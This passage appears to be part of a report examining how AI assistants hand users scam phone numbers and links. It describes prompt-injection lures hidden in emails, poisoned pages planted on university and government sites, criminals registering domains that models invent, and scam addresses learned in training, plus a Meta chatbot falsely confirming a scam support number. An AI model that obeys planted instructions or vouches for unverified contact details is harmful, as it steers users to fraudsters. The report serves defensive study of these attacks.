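At a 0.6 percent success rate, the invented warning scam in the previous section would lose money. Even if all 50,000 recipients asked for a summary, only 300 would see the warning, 9 would call and about 2 would pay. The criminal would take roughly $540 and spend $1,545. But most of the injections in this experiment were crude, such as commands to print random numbers, and nobody had adapted them to a particular assistant. The Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT attacks were adapted to their targets, and a criminal could also test an email on their own account before sending it out. The rate for a well-prepared lure could therefore be much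 higher.

### Why the warning looks like the assistant's own words

A model's answer doesn't mark which words came from the user's email and which the model wrote. The assistant's app or website then formats the answer for the screen with software called a renderer. ChatGPT's answers use Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation marks to turn plain text into headings, links or images. The renderer processes this notation the same way whether it came from the email or the model.

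As a result, an attacker's link becomes a working link in the assistant's answer, and it can appear as the words "Click here" with the address hidden. An attacker's image, including a QR code, also appears in the answer, with no sign that it came from someone else's server. Permiso mainly criticized ChatGPT for showing these items without a provenance label, a visible mark of where part of an answer came from. Microsoft also traced part of the Copilot problem to how some of its apps displayed and handled links.

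The summary also leaves out the sender's name and address. In the original email, these may make a reader wonder why a stranger is writing about their Google password. The summary appears in a panel with Google's or Microsoft's design, where a security alert from that company seems natural. Ahmeti told Underhill that the most interesting finding was how much more convincing the text became inside the assistant. Permiso calls this "trust transfer", but bases the idea on its own observations, not on a test with users.

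### How common these lures are

Three 2026 surveys of prompt injections on the open web show what the people who plant them are usually trying to achieve, though none has a separate category for phishing.

Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. Software looked for typical phrases, Gemini sorted the results and people checked them. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away. A smaller number aimed to steal data or delete files. Google didn't publish the share of each type, but found that malicious injections rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Most of these were simple, and many seemed to be experiments by individual website owners.

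In data from Unit 42's own security products, the most common aim of hidden instructions was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output (28.6 percent), followed by destroying data (14.2 percent). Two smaller categories are closer to phishing. Search manipulation (8.1 percent) includes a page that promoted a phishing site posing as a well-known betting company. Unauthorised transactions (6.2 percent) include payment links, but these mostly targeted software that can spend money without a person reading an answer first. Even if every case in both categories were phishing, that would be 14.3 percent of the total, though the "others" category, another quarter of cases, could include more.

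Khodayari and colleagues carried out the largest published count. They found 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages, using half of one Common Crawl archive and two search engines for internet-connected devices. Of these, 1,262 told the assistant to send the user to another website, which is the nearest match to a scam that ends in a link. The importance of that number depends on the unit:

| Unit | Total | With an instruction to send the user elsewhere | Share |
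|---|---|---|---|
| Injections | 15,387 | 1,262 | 8.2% |
| Pages | 11,722 | 359 | 3.1% |
| Hosts | 2,042 | 1 | 0.05% |

All of them were on a single host, so one person or company could have been responsible for the entire 8.2 percent. The study also doesn't establish that the other website was fraudulent. Site operators had placed about 78 percent of all the injections on their own pages, often to protect their content from AI companies. Injections of any kind were rare, appearing on about 8 of every million pages in the Common Crawl data.

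Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten more examples from live websites, some of them attempts at financial fraud. They confirm that criminals or pranksters have published such text, but ten selected cases can't show how common it is.

The surveys probably undercount lures like those in the three demonstrations. They searched for known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, but a polite request to add a notice at the end of a summary might contain none of them. A website can also show the hidden text only to AI assistants and send a harmless page to an archive. More importantly, Common Crawl doesn't contain private email, which carried two of the three attacks.

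Google's and Microsoft's statements about their own products are the main evidence for email. Both companies could search for hidden instructions, but neither explained in its statement how it had searched. Victims who rang the number would also have had little reason to report a problem with Gemini or Copilot, because they couldn't see the instructions and the warning seemed to come from Google or Microsoft. The absence of known cases therefore suggests that these attacks were not widespread when the companies made their statements, but it doesn't rule out small campaigns.

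## False contact details planted in the sources assistants search

The researchers who demonstrated the hidden-instruction attacks reported no victims, but by August 2025 people were already losing money to false phone numbers in AI answers. That month, Alex Rivlin needed a shuttle for a Royal Caribbean cruise and searched Google for the company's customer service number. An AI Overview showed him a scammer's number. According to Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning*, the person who answered knew the exact pickup location and quoted accurate prices, so Rivlin gave his card details. The next morning, he found fraudulent charges on the card.

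In *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers*, Jacobs traces the scheme to an older one in which criminals publish fake customer service numbers under the names of well-known companies. This is source poisoning, which works if the assistant simply reads a false page and repeats it.

### How a false page becomes an answer

An assistant that searches the web bases its answer on a handful of pages that its software selects and passes to the model. If one of them gives a false phone number and none gives the real one, the model has little basis for rejecting the false one. ConsumerAffairs describes a test in which researchers invented a business with no website, customers or history. Six of nine models recommended it 94 to 100 percent of the time when it was in the information they received, so for most of the models the only real obstacle was getting the business into the search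 results.

Search engines fight junk pages partly by favouring reputable websites, so scammers put their pages on those sites. Bullock's *SEO Poisoning* summarises findings that the security company ZeroFox published in July 2025. When ZeroFox's analysts searched for a major travel company's phone number, one of the top results was a PDF containing a false number, stored on a University of Michigan file-sharing drive. They then found dozens of similar PDFs on university and government sites, including those of Columbia University's business school and Pennsylvania's gambling regulator. Many were written as a customer's question about how to reach the company. The scammers also posted the material on Goodreads, a book review site, and Pastebin, a site for sharing text. Gemini and Google eventually presented one of the numbers as genuine.

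Scammers get files onto other people's websites by using upload pages that some universities and government offices open to outsiders, or by hacking the sites. Couch-Friedman reports that scammers have hacked the websites of universities, charities, museums, religious institutions and government bodies, and published PDFs there without the administrators noticing. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* found false support documents on 14 websites that scammers had probably hacked, including local government and university pages. A university can stop scammers from using its upload page by restricting who may add files, but after a hack it also has to find and fix the security flaw.

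These websites earned their reputations with pages their own staff wrote, but a search engine may give the same weight to a file uploaded by a stranger. A person who opened the file might wonder why a gambling regulator was giving out a travel company's phone number, but an assistant's answer can omit that clue. In the case Graphika analysed, an AI Overview combined the planted PDFs with genuine advice about Apple Pay and listed the scammer's number as a main contact. The genuine advice probably made the number more believable. After comparing eight AI search tools, the Columbia Journalism Review warned that their authoritative tone can make it hard for users to tell accurate information from errors.

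Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* cites a Fudan University study in which AI search engines filtered out 99.78 percent of attacks that relied on traditional search-engine tricks. Attacks designed for AI search doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached the answers. Netcraft doesn't give the starting rate, so the doubled rate could still be low.

Honest companies write pages that AI assistants are likely to use, a practice marketers call generative engine optimisation, so a page clearly written for AI assistants isn't necessarily a scam. Some of the scammers in the Globes report also put emojis and unusual characters in their phone numbers, which helped them get past filters, though the models could still read the numbers.

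ZeroFox's findings don't establish Bullock's claim that these campaigns train language models on false information. Gemini could have found the number through a live search rather than learned it in training. A number found by searching can disappear from the assistant's answers once every copy is gone from the web, while one learned in training may stay until the developer replaces the model. Removing every copy is difficult because, according to Globes, archived copies on sites such as archive.org continue to supply false numbers to AI search tools after the original posts are gone.

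### Why repetition looks like corroboration

ZeroFox's analysts thought the models accepted the false numbers partly because there were many copies of them, spread across a variety of reputable sites. A phone number that appears on several websites usually deserves more confidence, but only if the websites got it from different places.

Suppose, as an invented figure, that a web page is four times as likely to list a particular number for an airline if the number is real. A reader who started at even odds should put the odds that the number is real at 4 to 1 after seeing the page. Five pages that each got the number independently would raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 1,024 to 1. If four of the pages copied the first, the odds would still be 4 to 1.

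A language model's answers can read as if it had counted every copy separately, though it doesn't work through this sum. The marketing agency Seer Interactive noticed this in AI answers about itself, which mentioned a high turnover of account managers. The claim came from one client's five-year-old review, which had spread across five review sites and was the only review of the agency on three of them. Pages containing it turned up for 38 percent of the test questions the agency asked about itself, and the answers gave the impression that several clients had made the same complaint. The law firm Reed Smith calls this reliance on "inferred consensus", meaning that the system treats agreement between pages as a substitute for checking the fact.

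Ignoring repeated phone numbers wouldn't solve the problem, because genuine numbers spread in the same way. A company publishes its number, a directory copies it, and other directories copy that directory. The real number and the false one can therefore leave similar traces on the web, but only the real one leads back to an official channel that the company controls and publishes.

Assistants often rely on third-party sites for information about companies. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* describes a test of seven models with 178 questions about brands. Of the sources the models cited, 59 percent were third-party sites, such as the customer service directory GetHuman. These sites may list the right number, but a reader can't confirm it there as they could on the company's own page.

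### Questions with few good answers

A single false page can be enough to mislead search tools when no other page contradicts it. In February 2026, a technology journalist claimed on his own website to be the best in his profession at eating hot dogs, and Netcraft reports that several major search tools repeated the claim. Presumably, no other page covered the subject, so the tools had nothing to compare it with. Researchers call a gap like this a data void.

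Data voids also exist for famous companies, which more people are likely to ask about. Emirates has a large website, but it may not explain how to speak to a person about a missed connection. A scammer's page that does explain this can then be the closest match to a customer's question.

Customers also turn to a search engine when the official channel fails. Couch-Friedman describes Marcia Hannon, one of six travellers in their 70s and 80s flying from Boston to Geneva via Zurich. Swiss International Air Lines changed one of the flights, leaving the group too little time to connect. The phone number on their tickets no longer worked, and after more than an hour the airline's online chat still showed 47 people ahead of Hannon, so she searched Google for a number and called the one it displayed.

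A man answered immediately and offered to change the tickets and refund the old ones. He emailed Hannon a card authorisation form with the Swiss logo, and she signed it. Moments later, American Express notified her of a $4,500 charge from WHOP, a digital marketplace with no connection to the airline. American Express had already flagged the charge as suspicious. Hannon hung up and reported the fraud.

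Couch-Friedman writes that Google displayed the number, but doesn't say whether it appeared in an AI answer or among the ordinary search results. She also reports that Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search tool, have been presenting scam call centres' numbers as the official lines of major travel companies. Hannon's experience shows how such a call centre treats callers, but it isn't a confirmed case of an AI answer leading to fraud. Rivlin's case is better evidence of that, because Android Authority reports that he named AI Overviews as the source.

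Assistants seem more likely to give risky links when the question is obscure. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports on a shopping test by Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters. In the test, 16 percent of answers to questions about international delivery and regional websites led to risky sites, compared with about 9 percent of answers overall. Risky links were about half as common for well-known brands as for small ones. The models made up some of the regional shops, so planted pages don't explain the whole difference.

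### Scam numbers for airlines and payment apps

In December 2025, the AI security company Aurascape reported that an AI assistant had given a scam call centre's number as the official Emirates reservations line. Researchers who asked about booking a British Airways flight got the same US number, described as a "commonly used" reservations line. Google's AI Overviews also gave several false numbers for Emirates, with step-by-step booking instructions. Qi Deng, who led the research, stressed that the model had not made the number up and that the assistant had done "exactly what it was designed to do".

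Two competing airlines are unlikely to share a reservations line, so the repeated number was a warning sign. But each customer normally asks about one airline and would not see the repetition. An assistant that treats every conversation separately would miss it too. The company running the assistant could look for it by comparing answers about different brands.

Squire, in *Trust Under Attack*, describes a similar result from February 2026. During a winter storm that cancelled more than 5,000 flights in the United States, researchers at the security company F-Secure asked ChatGPT for airlines' customer service numbers. Several were fraudulent, and scammers answered when the researchers called. One number appeared for more than one airline, and the person who answered it claimed to be from "Microsoft Customer Support". F-Secure concluded that an existing technical support scam had probably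 expanded to airline customers.

The calls make this stronger evidence than a screenshot of a wrong number. They also make it unlikely that ChatGPT invented the numbers, because a made-up number would almost never reach a working scam call centre. F-Secure also found search results promoting fraudulent numbers, which points to planted pages. But Squire doesn't report how many numbers ChatGPT gave in total, so the test doesn't provide an error rate.

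Graphika's case involved users of Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App, services for sending money by phone. Some of the false numbers appeared in searches about how to report fraud. A person who had just lost money to one criminal could therefore call another while trying to get help, and might willingly discuss the account because that was the reason for the call.

Graphika had tracked the number from the AI Overview in nearly identical scams since at least November 2016. Most of the numbers Cisco Talos found in scam emails were active for only a day, so this one suggests that planted numbers can last much longer. It's only one number, though, and investigators are more likely to notice a long-lived one. Its history also shows that some of these operations are much older than AI Overviews. The scammers may simply have kept publishing the same sort of page until a new kind of search tool began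 using it.

*Dark Sourcery*, published by researchers at Vigilance Security in September 2026, is the broadest of these studies and the source of the Globes report on overcharging call centres. The study covers 374 brands, including airlines such as Delta, Lufthansa and Qatar Airways, the travel platforms Airbnb and TripAdvisor, and the banks Chase, Citi and Wells Fargo. Globes reports that thousands of new malicious posts appear every day.

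The 374 brands are those against which the researchers' system found an active campaign, whether or not ChatGPT or Google gave out a false number for them. The researchers did document scam numbers in AI answers, but Google and OpenAI rejected their reports. OpenAI said the findings were "not reproducible".

In the ConsumerAffairs report, about half of the recommended brands changed when researchers asked the same question twice on several major AI platforms. Because answers vary this way, an error can be hard to reproduce and still affect many people. If a false number appears in 5 percent of answers to a question, a tester who asks once has a 95 percent chance of missing it, and one who asks 20 times still has a 36 percent chance. The tester would have to ask 59 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that the error doesn't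 occur, and one screenshot can't show whether it is common.

### Fake shops and downloads

Two companies have tested how often assistants show dangerous or doubtful links.

| | Netcraft | Podqi |
|---|---|---|
| Date of test | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| Assistants | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity | ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity |
| Questions | How to reach the login pages of large banks and retailers | Where to buy 151 brands and where to find their regional websites |
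| Answers collected | 2,905 | 6,795 |
| What counted | A link to a malicious site | Any mention of a shop impersonating a brand, a suspected seller of counterfeits or an abandoned web address |
| Share of answers affected | 1.7% | About 9% |

Podqi's rate is five times Netcraft's, but most of the gap could come from Podqi's broader definition, which includes sellers of knock-off handbags, and its harder questions. Netcraft asked about login pages, and a bank's login page is well documented.

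Netcraft also reports that 0.28 percent of the links in the same test were malicious, a lower figure than the 1.7 percent of answers because each answer contained about seven links. Of the 20,706 links, roughly 58 were malicious, spread over about 49 answers. The 0.28 percent figure is the chance that a link clicked at random leads to a malicious site, but people probably don't choose at random. In one Copilot answer, the first link led to a fake Wells Fargo login page. In another case, an assistant recommended a fake shop when asked about the official website of Kohl's, an American department store.

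In Podqi's test, which The Verge reported in November 2026, Perplexity showed risky sites most often and Gemini least often. Some answers that showed a risky site told the shopper to avoid it, but more than half recommended it, so about one in 20 of all the answers sent the shopper to a shop that Podqi considered unsafe. In one of those answers, Perplexity called an unrelated website the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that the goods were authentic.

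Warnings were rare, and most came from ChatGPT. It warned the shopper in 24 percent of its answers that showed a risky site, compared with 9 percent for all three assistants together. If Podqi asked each assistant the same number of questions, Gemini and Perplexity warned shoppers in only about 3 percent of such answers. ChatGPT therefore seems to have had information that some sites were suspicious, but it still showed them.

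Podqi counted abandoned web addresses because a scammer can buy one later, so the test partly measures future risk. An answer that leads to a dead page today could lead to a fake shop next month. Antipov points out that Podqi used questions it had prepared, not ones from real shoppers, and that the results don't show how many people followed the links or lost money.

The share of risky answers also fell from 12 percent in the test's first round to 7 percent in its second, although both took place in September. Antipov doesn't explain the drop. The assistants may have improved, or the pages available to them may have changed. A figure from a single round can go out of date within weeks.

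TechSpot reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver found links in ChatGPT's shopping results to copies of two British retailers' websites, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. The copies accepted orders, delivered nothing and stole the buyers' payment details. In a November 2025 test by F-Secure, ChatGPT repeated a fake shop's claim that it was going out of business. The scammer had written the claim to rush the shop's visitors into buying, but ChatGPT passed it on to people who hadn't opened the website.

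A link can also lead to a harmful download. In May 2026, Microsoft described a campaign that used more than 150 web addresses to imitate the makers of free utilities such as CrystalDiskInfo and HWMonitor. People who use these programs often own powerful graphics cards, which the attackers wanted for mining cryptocurrency. The download contained the real program and a malicious file that secretly installed ScreenConnect, a legitimate remote-access product of the kind that fake support agents talk victims through installing. Microsoft warned that the attackers could later use this access to steal data or install ransomware.

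Manipulated search results were the main route to these sites, and Microsoft's evidence about chatbots is less direct. Microsoft cites reports from April 2026 that chatbots may have given users links to the malicious addresses. It also found traffic records on VirusTotal, the link-checking service, that listed chatbots as a possible source of visitors. Microsoft based its conclusion on "observed patterns and correlated data sources", and described its one example of a chatbot's answer as illustrative, not a sign of a wider fault in any particular service. Some people probably got the links from chatbots, but Microsoft doesn't estimate how many did, or how many of them installed the software.

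### Brands, answers and victims

The count of 374 brands in *Dark Sourcery* measures how widely scammers are trying, while Netcraft's and Podqi's percentages measure how often assistants showed bad links in response to chosen questions. Estimating the number of victims from either would also require knowing how many people ask such questions and what they do with the answers. For example, a campaign against a bank might never reach an assistant, while one successful page about an airline could reach thousands of stranded travellers.

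Confirmed victims are much harder to find. Couch-Friedman regularly helps travellers who called a scam number that Google recommended, though she doesn't separate AI answers from other results. According to The National CIO Review's *AI Search Summaries Are Being Manipulated by Scammers*, The Washington Post and Digital Trends had found scam numbers in AI Overviews, and banks and credit unions had warned their customers.

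Several of these reports describe the same victim. Rivlin described his experience on Facebook, Digital Trends reported it, and Android Authority cited Digital Trends. Jacobs and Frank on Fraud tell the same story. The articles are accurate, unlike the planted PDFs, but counting them as separate cases would be the same mistake as counting every copy of a false phone number.

Most of the other evidence comes from companies that benefit when potential customers are worried. ZeroFox and Netcraft offer to find and remove fraudulent content, Podqi fights counterfeiters for brands, and Aurascape sells security for AI systems. These companies also choose which questions to test and which answers to publish, so their dramatic examples are weak evidence that a problem is common.

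The findings from ZeroFox, F-Secure and Netcraft are more convincing than some others. ZeroFox named websites that carried the false documents, so other people could check them, and F-Secure's researchers called the numbers. Netcraft published a fairly low rate, although a higher one would have helped it advertise. The use of university and government websites is especially well supported, because ZeroFox, Graphika, the Vigilance researchers and Couch-Friedman all describe it. They may have read one another's work, but they give different examples.

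The largest gap is the lack of an error rate for phone numbers. Bullock, Squire and Globes describe false numbers in AI answers but don't give a rate, and the two tests that do give rates cover links. A rate of one in 550, the break-even point in the invented refund example, would be hard to detect. A tester who asked the question 50 times would have about a 9 percent chance of seeing the false number.

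## Wrong numbers and web addresses that models produce themselves

Assistants would still give out some wrong phone numbers and web addresses if every planted page disappeared, because models can make them up. Most of these errors lead the user to a dead link or an unrelated person. An error becomes a scam when a criminal gets control of the address before the user visits it, or when the model reproduces a scam address from its training data.

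### How a model makes up a contact detail

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text, so it produces a phone number a few digits at a time. Its training data contains a huge quantity of phone numbers, which makes their general pattern easy to learn. But one small hotel's number may appear on only a handful of pages, and the model may not have retained it. The model can still produce digits that fit the pattern, in an answer worded as confidently as a correct one. Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace says in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Models Mislead Users on Login URLs* that language models generate information rather than retrieve it. Web search gives the model pages to copy from, but it may still make up a number if none of them contains the right one.

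Web addresses are easier to guess than phone numbers because companies usually name their websites after themselves. A model that joins a bank's name to the word "business" may get the right address for the bank's business customers, but a wrong address made this way is just as believable.

A criminal can exploit an invented web address much more easily than an invented phone number. Anyone can register an unclaimed domain name, often within minutes. A US toll-free prefix has about 8 million possible numbers, so if a model produced them all equally often, a criminal who held 100 of them would receive only one in 80,000 of the misdirected calls. Models produce some numbers more often than others, so a criminal could in principle look for one that recurs, but would then have to get that exact number from a phone company.

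### How often models get login pages wrong

The best-known test dates from July 2025. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes how researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family of models where to log in to 50 brands. They used ordinary questions, such as one from a user who had lost a bookmark. The models gave 131 different hostnames (a company may have several, for instance one for its main site and one for its login page). These belonged to 97 domains:

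| Who controlled the domain | Domains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The right brand | 64 | 66% |
| Nobody, or an owner who had put no active content there | 28 | 29% |
| An unrelated, legitimate business | 5 | 5% |

None of the 97 domains was a phishing site. The danger lay in the 28 that were inactive. A criminal could have registered some of these but would have had to buy others, which were "parked", meaning that someone already owned them.

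Netcraft's figures count each domain once, however many answers it appeared in. They therefore don't support Netcraft's conclusion that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand doesn't own, or Infosecurity Magazine's report that the models were wrong more than a third of the time. If a model gives a bank's real address 98 times out of 100 and makes up a different one each of the other two times, two of its three domains are wrong, but only 2 percent of its answers are. The true error rate for GPT-4.1 could have been well below 34 percent.

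Netcraft also found that credit unions and regional banks fared worse than global companies. It attributes this to training data, which contains less about small institutions.

In a separate example from the same report, someone asked Perplexity for the Wells Fargo login page. The first link led to a phishing copy of the bank's site that a scammer had built with Google's free website service, and the real site appeared further down. Perplexity searches the web, and this page already existed, so the error belongs with the planted sources in the previous section and is little evidence of how often models invent addresses.

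Nobody seems to have repeated the 2025 test on the models of late 2026. The closest is Netcraft's June 2026 test of four assistants, which also included questions about login pages and covered products that search the web. It found malicious links in 1.7 percent of answers. This figure can't be compared with the earlier 34 percent, because the 2025 test counted any domain the brand didn't own, including unregistered ones, while the 2026 test counted only links to malicious sites. Newer assistants still seem to make up addresses, since some of the regional shops they named in Podqi's shopping test did not exist.

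Seer Interactive tested seven models on phone numbers and found that Gemini was the most accurate, at 89 percent, and ChatGPT the least, at 68 percent. The agency's headline figure is a 36 percent error rate, which must measure something other than the average across the seven models if the worst of them was wrong 32 percent of the time. A wrong number in this test might be out of date or copied from a directory rather than invented. Even so, the results suggest that wrong phone numbers are common, and most presumably don't belong to scammers.

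### Registering the domains that models suggest

Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026, describes how an attacker would probably exploit domains that models invent. The attacker asks models many questions about a brand, notes which of the suggested domains don't exist, registers the most promising ones and puts up a copy of the brand's website. Blocklists have no record of a domain on its first day, so they probably won't stop anyone from visiting it.

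The attack depends on a model inventing the same domain for many users, because registering a domain that the model rarely repeats would catch almost nobody. Unit 42 therefore looked for domains that two models both produced, and that each model kept producing at different settings of temperature, which controls how often a model chooses a less likely word. A domain that comes up even at a low temperature is close to the model's most likely output, so many users may see it.

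Unit 42's software put 685,339 questions about 913 brands to the two models, which produced 2.1 million different web addresses. About 37 percent of these led nowhere. A criminal can't use most of them, as an imaginary bank at bank.example shows:

| What the model invented | Example | Share of dead addresses | Can a criminal register it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A page on a real website | bank.example/refunds | 49.7% | No, the bank owns the domain |
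| A subdomain of a real domain | refunds.bank.example | 39.5% | No, the bank controls its subdomains |
| A whole domain | bank-refunds.example | 10.8% | Yes, if nobody else has |

Unit 42 reports that the dead addresses contained about 250,000 domains available for registration, but by its own breakdown only about 87,000 of the addresses had an invented domain. Even 87,000 would be nearly 100 domains per brand.

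The 37 percent is also not the error rate an ordinary user would see, because Unit 42 wrote its questions to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a question's assumptions. For example, it asked for the administrative dashboard of a postal service's online marketplace, as though the public could use one. Both models were also small, inexpensive versions released in the first half of 2025.

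Unit 42 then watched for anyone registering the domains on its list. On 8 March 2026, the models produced 13 addresses on a domain resembling the postal marketplace's. Someone registered the domain 23 days later and used it for a copy of the marketplace that stole card details and identity documents. In another case, registration came 51 days later, and the site offered a malicious Android app in the name of a national postal service. Unit 42 also lists fake sites for two betting companies and a European bank.

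These cases show that models can predict which domains criminals will register, but not that the criminals got the names from a model. Phishers have long added words like "login", "app" and "business" to company names, and a model trained on the web would make the same guesses. One of Unit 42's examples supports this reading, because a criminal had registered a domain imitating a bank in the United Arab Emirates 11 months before the models suggested it. The person behind the fake marketplace did use an AI coding assistant, but the evidence is that it helped to build the site, not to choose the address. Unit 42 also doesn't identify any victim who reached one of these sites through an AI answer.

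If a model generates a plausible domain that a criminal has independently chosen, anyone who follows the model's suggestion still reaches the criminal's site.

A brand could itself register the wrong domains that models are most likely to produce. Netcraft considers this impractical because there are endless variations and models will keep producing more. Netcraft sells a competing service, removing fake sites, but it is reasonable to object that registration can't cover every domain. Covering some of them may still be worthwhile. At an assumed $10 a year per domain, a bank could hold the 100 that models suggest most often for $1,000 a year. It would have to update the list as models change, which might be difficult for a credit union with few staff.

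### Scam addresses that a model learned in training

A model can also produce the address of an existing scam without searching the web. In November 2024, a man asked ChatGPT for a script to buy cryptocurrency on pump.fun, a trading platform that had no official interface for such programs. ChatGPT wrote one that used a fraudulent service and sent that service his wallet's private key, the secret code that controls the money. The script contained errors, and he fixed them over several rounds with ChatGPT's help. He lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes of running the final version.

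The scammers had published instructions for their service on several sites that programmers use, including GitHub and Stack Exchange. Netcraft found at least five developers who had copied the malicious code into their own public projects. Those copies may also end up in the training data for future models.

Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026), in *Scam2Prompt*, tested whether this was an isolated case. They collected 28,570 pages that still opened from two public lists of scam addresses. Their software extracted the visible text from each page and gave it to three models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout), which wrote programming requests that the page might seem to answer. The same three models and a fourth, DeepSeek-V3, then wrote code for those requests. The software checked every web address in the code with three security services and counted an address as malicious if any of them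 flagged it. Three of the researchers then read the requests that had produced malicious code to confirm that a programmer could plausibly make them.

The four models produced more than a million programs. On average, 4.24 percent contained a malicious address, ranging from 3.19 to 5.94 percent depending on which models wrote the request and the code. These rates apply to tasks derived from scam pages, many of them about cryptocurrency, where fake services are common. The risk would be much lower for an unrelated task, such as writing a program to sort holiday photos.

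Chen and colleagues then selected 1,377 requests that had led all four models to write malicious code, and tried them on seven models released in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, writing malicious code for 12.9 percent of the requests, and DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 had the highest, at 47.3 percent. The researchers call this a stress test because they chose requests that had already caused failures. Gemini's rate was low in large part because it refused 40 percent of the requests. Among those it completed, its rate was 22.3 percent, close to GPT-5's 24.7 percent.

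The paper concludes that scam material has contaminated training data on a large scale, and that the problem persisted from the 2024 models to the 2025 models. The evidence for this is fairly strong. The models had no web access during the main tests, so they couldn't have found the addresses by searching. About a quarter of the 1,377 requests named a scam site, which a model could have repeated, but excluding those requests gives almost the same range, from 13.8 to 48.8 percent. The models also produced scam domains that were missing from the lists, and the wallet company MetaMask confirmed 62 of them and added them to its blocklist. Some matches may be chance guesses, like the bank domain in Unit 42's report, but guesswork is unlikely to explain tens of thousands of malicious programs.

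Standard safety filters barely helped. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of 3,452 malicious programs, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8 percent. Both tools are designed to detect harmful content, and a program containing a scam address looks like any other program. When the researchers let GPT-4o search the web and told it to check every address, its rate on the stress test fell from 50 to 29 percent. They recommend checking each address against a security service before the user sees the code, which no major model did as far as they knew.

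### Confirming a scammer's number

Models can also wrongly confirm a scam number that the user supplies. *Man caught in scam after AI told him fake Facebook customer support* (Willison, 2024) describes a man who searched Google for Facebook's support line and found a number that looked suspicious. He asked Meta's chatbot in Facebook Messenger whether the number was a Facebook help line. The chatbot replied that it was "indeed a legitimate Facebook support number" and that Meta listed it as a contact. Both statements were false. The number belonged to a scammer who told callers to download an app so that he could help them.

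The chatbot invented the connection between the number and the company, not the number itself, probably because the question already suggested that connection. Neither a filter that stops models from making up phone numbers nor the removal of planted pages would prevent this error. It is also more harmful than an ordinary wrong answer, because the man was doing what security advice recommends when he had doubts and checked with a source that carried the company's name.

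A chatbot's confirmation of a phone number is useful only if the chatbot would have rejected a false one. Suppose, hypothetically, that a chatbot confirms 95 percent of real numbers and 80 percent of false ones. A user who thought a number had a 50 percent chance of being real should raise that to only 54 percent after a "yes". Most people would probably take the "yes" as proof that the number is real.

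This is one case from 2024, and today's assistants may handle such questions better. Netcraft, Podqi and Seer Interactive didn't test this, because they asked assistants to provide contact details rather than confirm them. A useful test would mix real and false numbers and measure how often the assistant accepts each.

### Private people who get the calls

An invented number can do harm even if no criminal is involved. *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes Fernando, a 39-year-old Spanish engineer who received at least eight calls and messages meant for businesses between August and October 2026. The first came from a woman who wanted a refund from an online pharmacy. She sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, one of Google's models, gave his number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact.

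Other people wrote or called about a used mountain bike, an order of mangoes and a car wash. One woman asked about a vaginal laser treatment in a message that showed her name and photograph. When Fernando could trace where people had got the number, the source was nearly always Gemini Flash, but a Russian cook looking for work had got it from ChatGPT.

The reason ChatGPT and Gemini give out Fernando's mobile number is still unknown. *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (Elia, 2026) offers two possible explanations. Fernando has had the number since 2021 and suspects that it once belonged to a company. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, finds it plausible that the assistants are picking it up from pages that link it to businesses. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests that the models may be generating it without any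 such pages, since they favour some sequences of digits over others. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* adds that Google also named hallucination as a possible cause, and that an ordinary Google search for the number found nothing.

Neither explanation fits perfectly. An old listing would normally connect the number with one business, not with a pharmacy, a bicycle shop and a restaurant. Two companies' models generating digits independently would be very unlikely to produce the same mobile number. If web designers once used the number as a sample in page templates, that would explain both facts, but this is a guess.

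The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) describes a user who asked for a train company's contact details and got a private person's number. Futurism reports that Meta's chatbot gave out the work number of a journalist named Price as its own. It told one user to save the number to add the chatbot to a WhatsApp group, and people in several South American countries then contacted Price, thinking he was Meta AI.

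Price's and Fernando's cases show that a model can give the same wrong number to many unconnected people. Fernando told the woman with the pharmacy order that she had the wrong person. A criminal with that number could have offered her the refund and asked for her card details.

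## What makes people call or click

The woman who contacted Fernando about her pharmacy refund had asked Gemini for a phone number and used the one it gave her. Scammers use false security warnings to frighten or hurry people, but nobody had done that to her.

Most research on this kind of persuasion uses email. Researchers or employers send harmless imitation phishing emails to people who don't know they are being tested, and count how many do what the email asks. Sommestad and Karlzén, in *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, pooled the results of 48 papers and found that an average of 21 percent of recipients fell for the emails. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed tests at a large research university, where staff clicked on 12.5 percent of the emails. Not every click would lead to a loss, since only 3 percent entered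 a password in the tests that asked for one.

### Urgency and authority

Sommestad and Karlzén compared eight pairs of results from emails with and without an established persuasion tactic, such as authority or urgency. On average, the emails with the tactic succeeded 2.6 times as often, with a likely range of 1.8 to 3.7. The effect is large, but few studies had tested such tactics separately, and their results differed.

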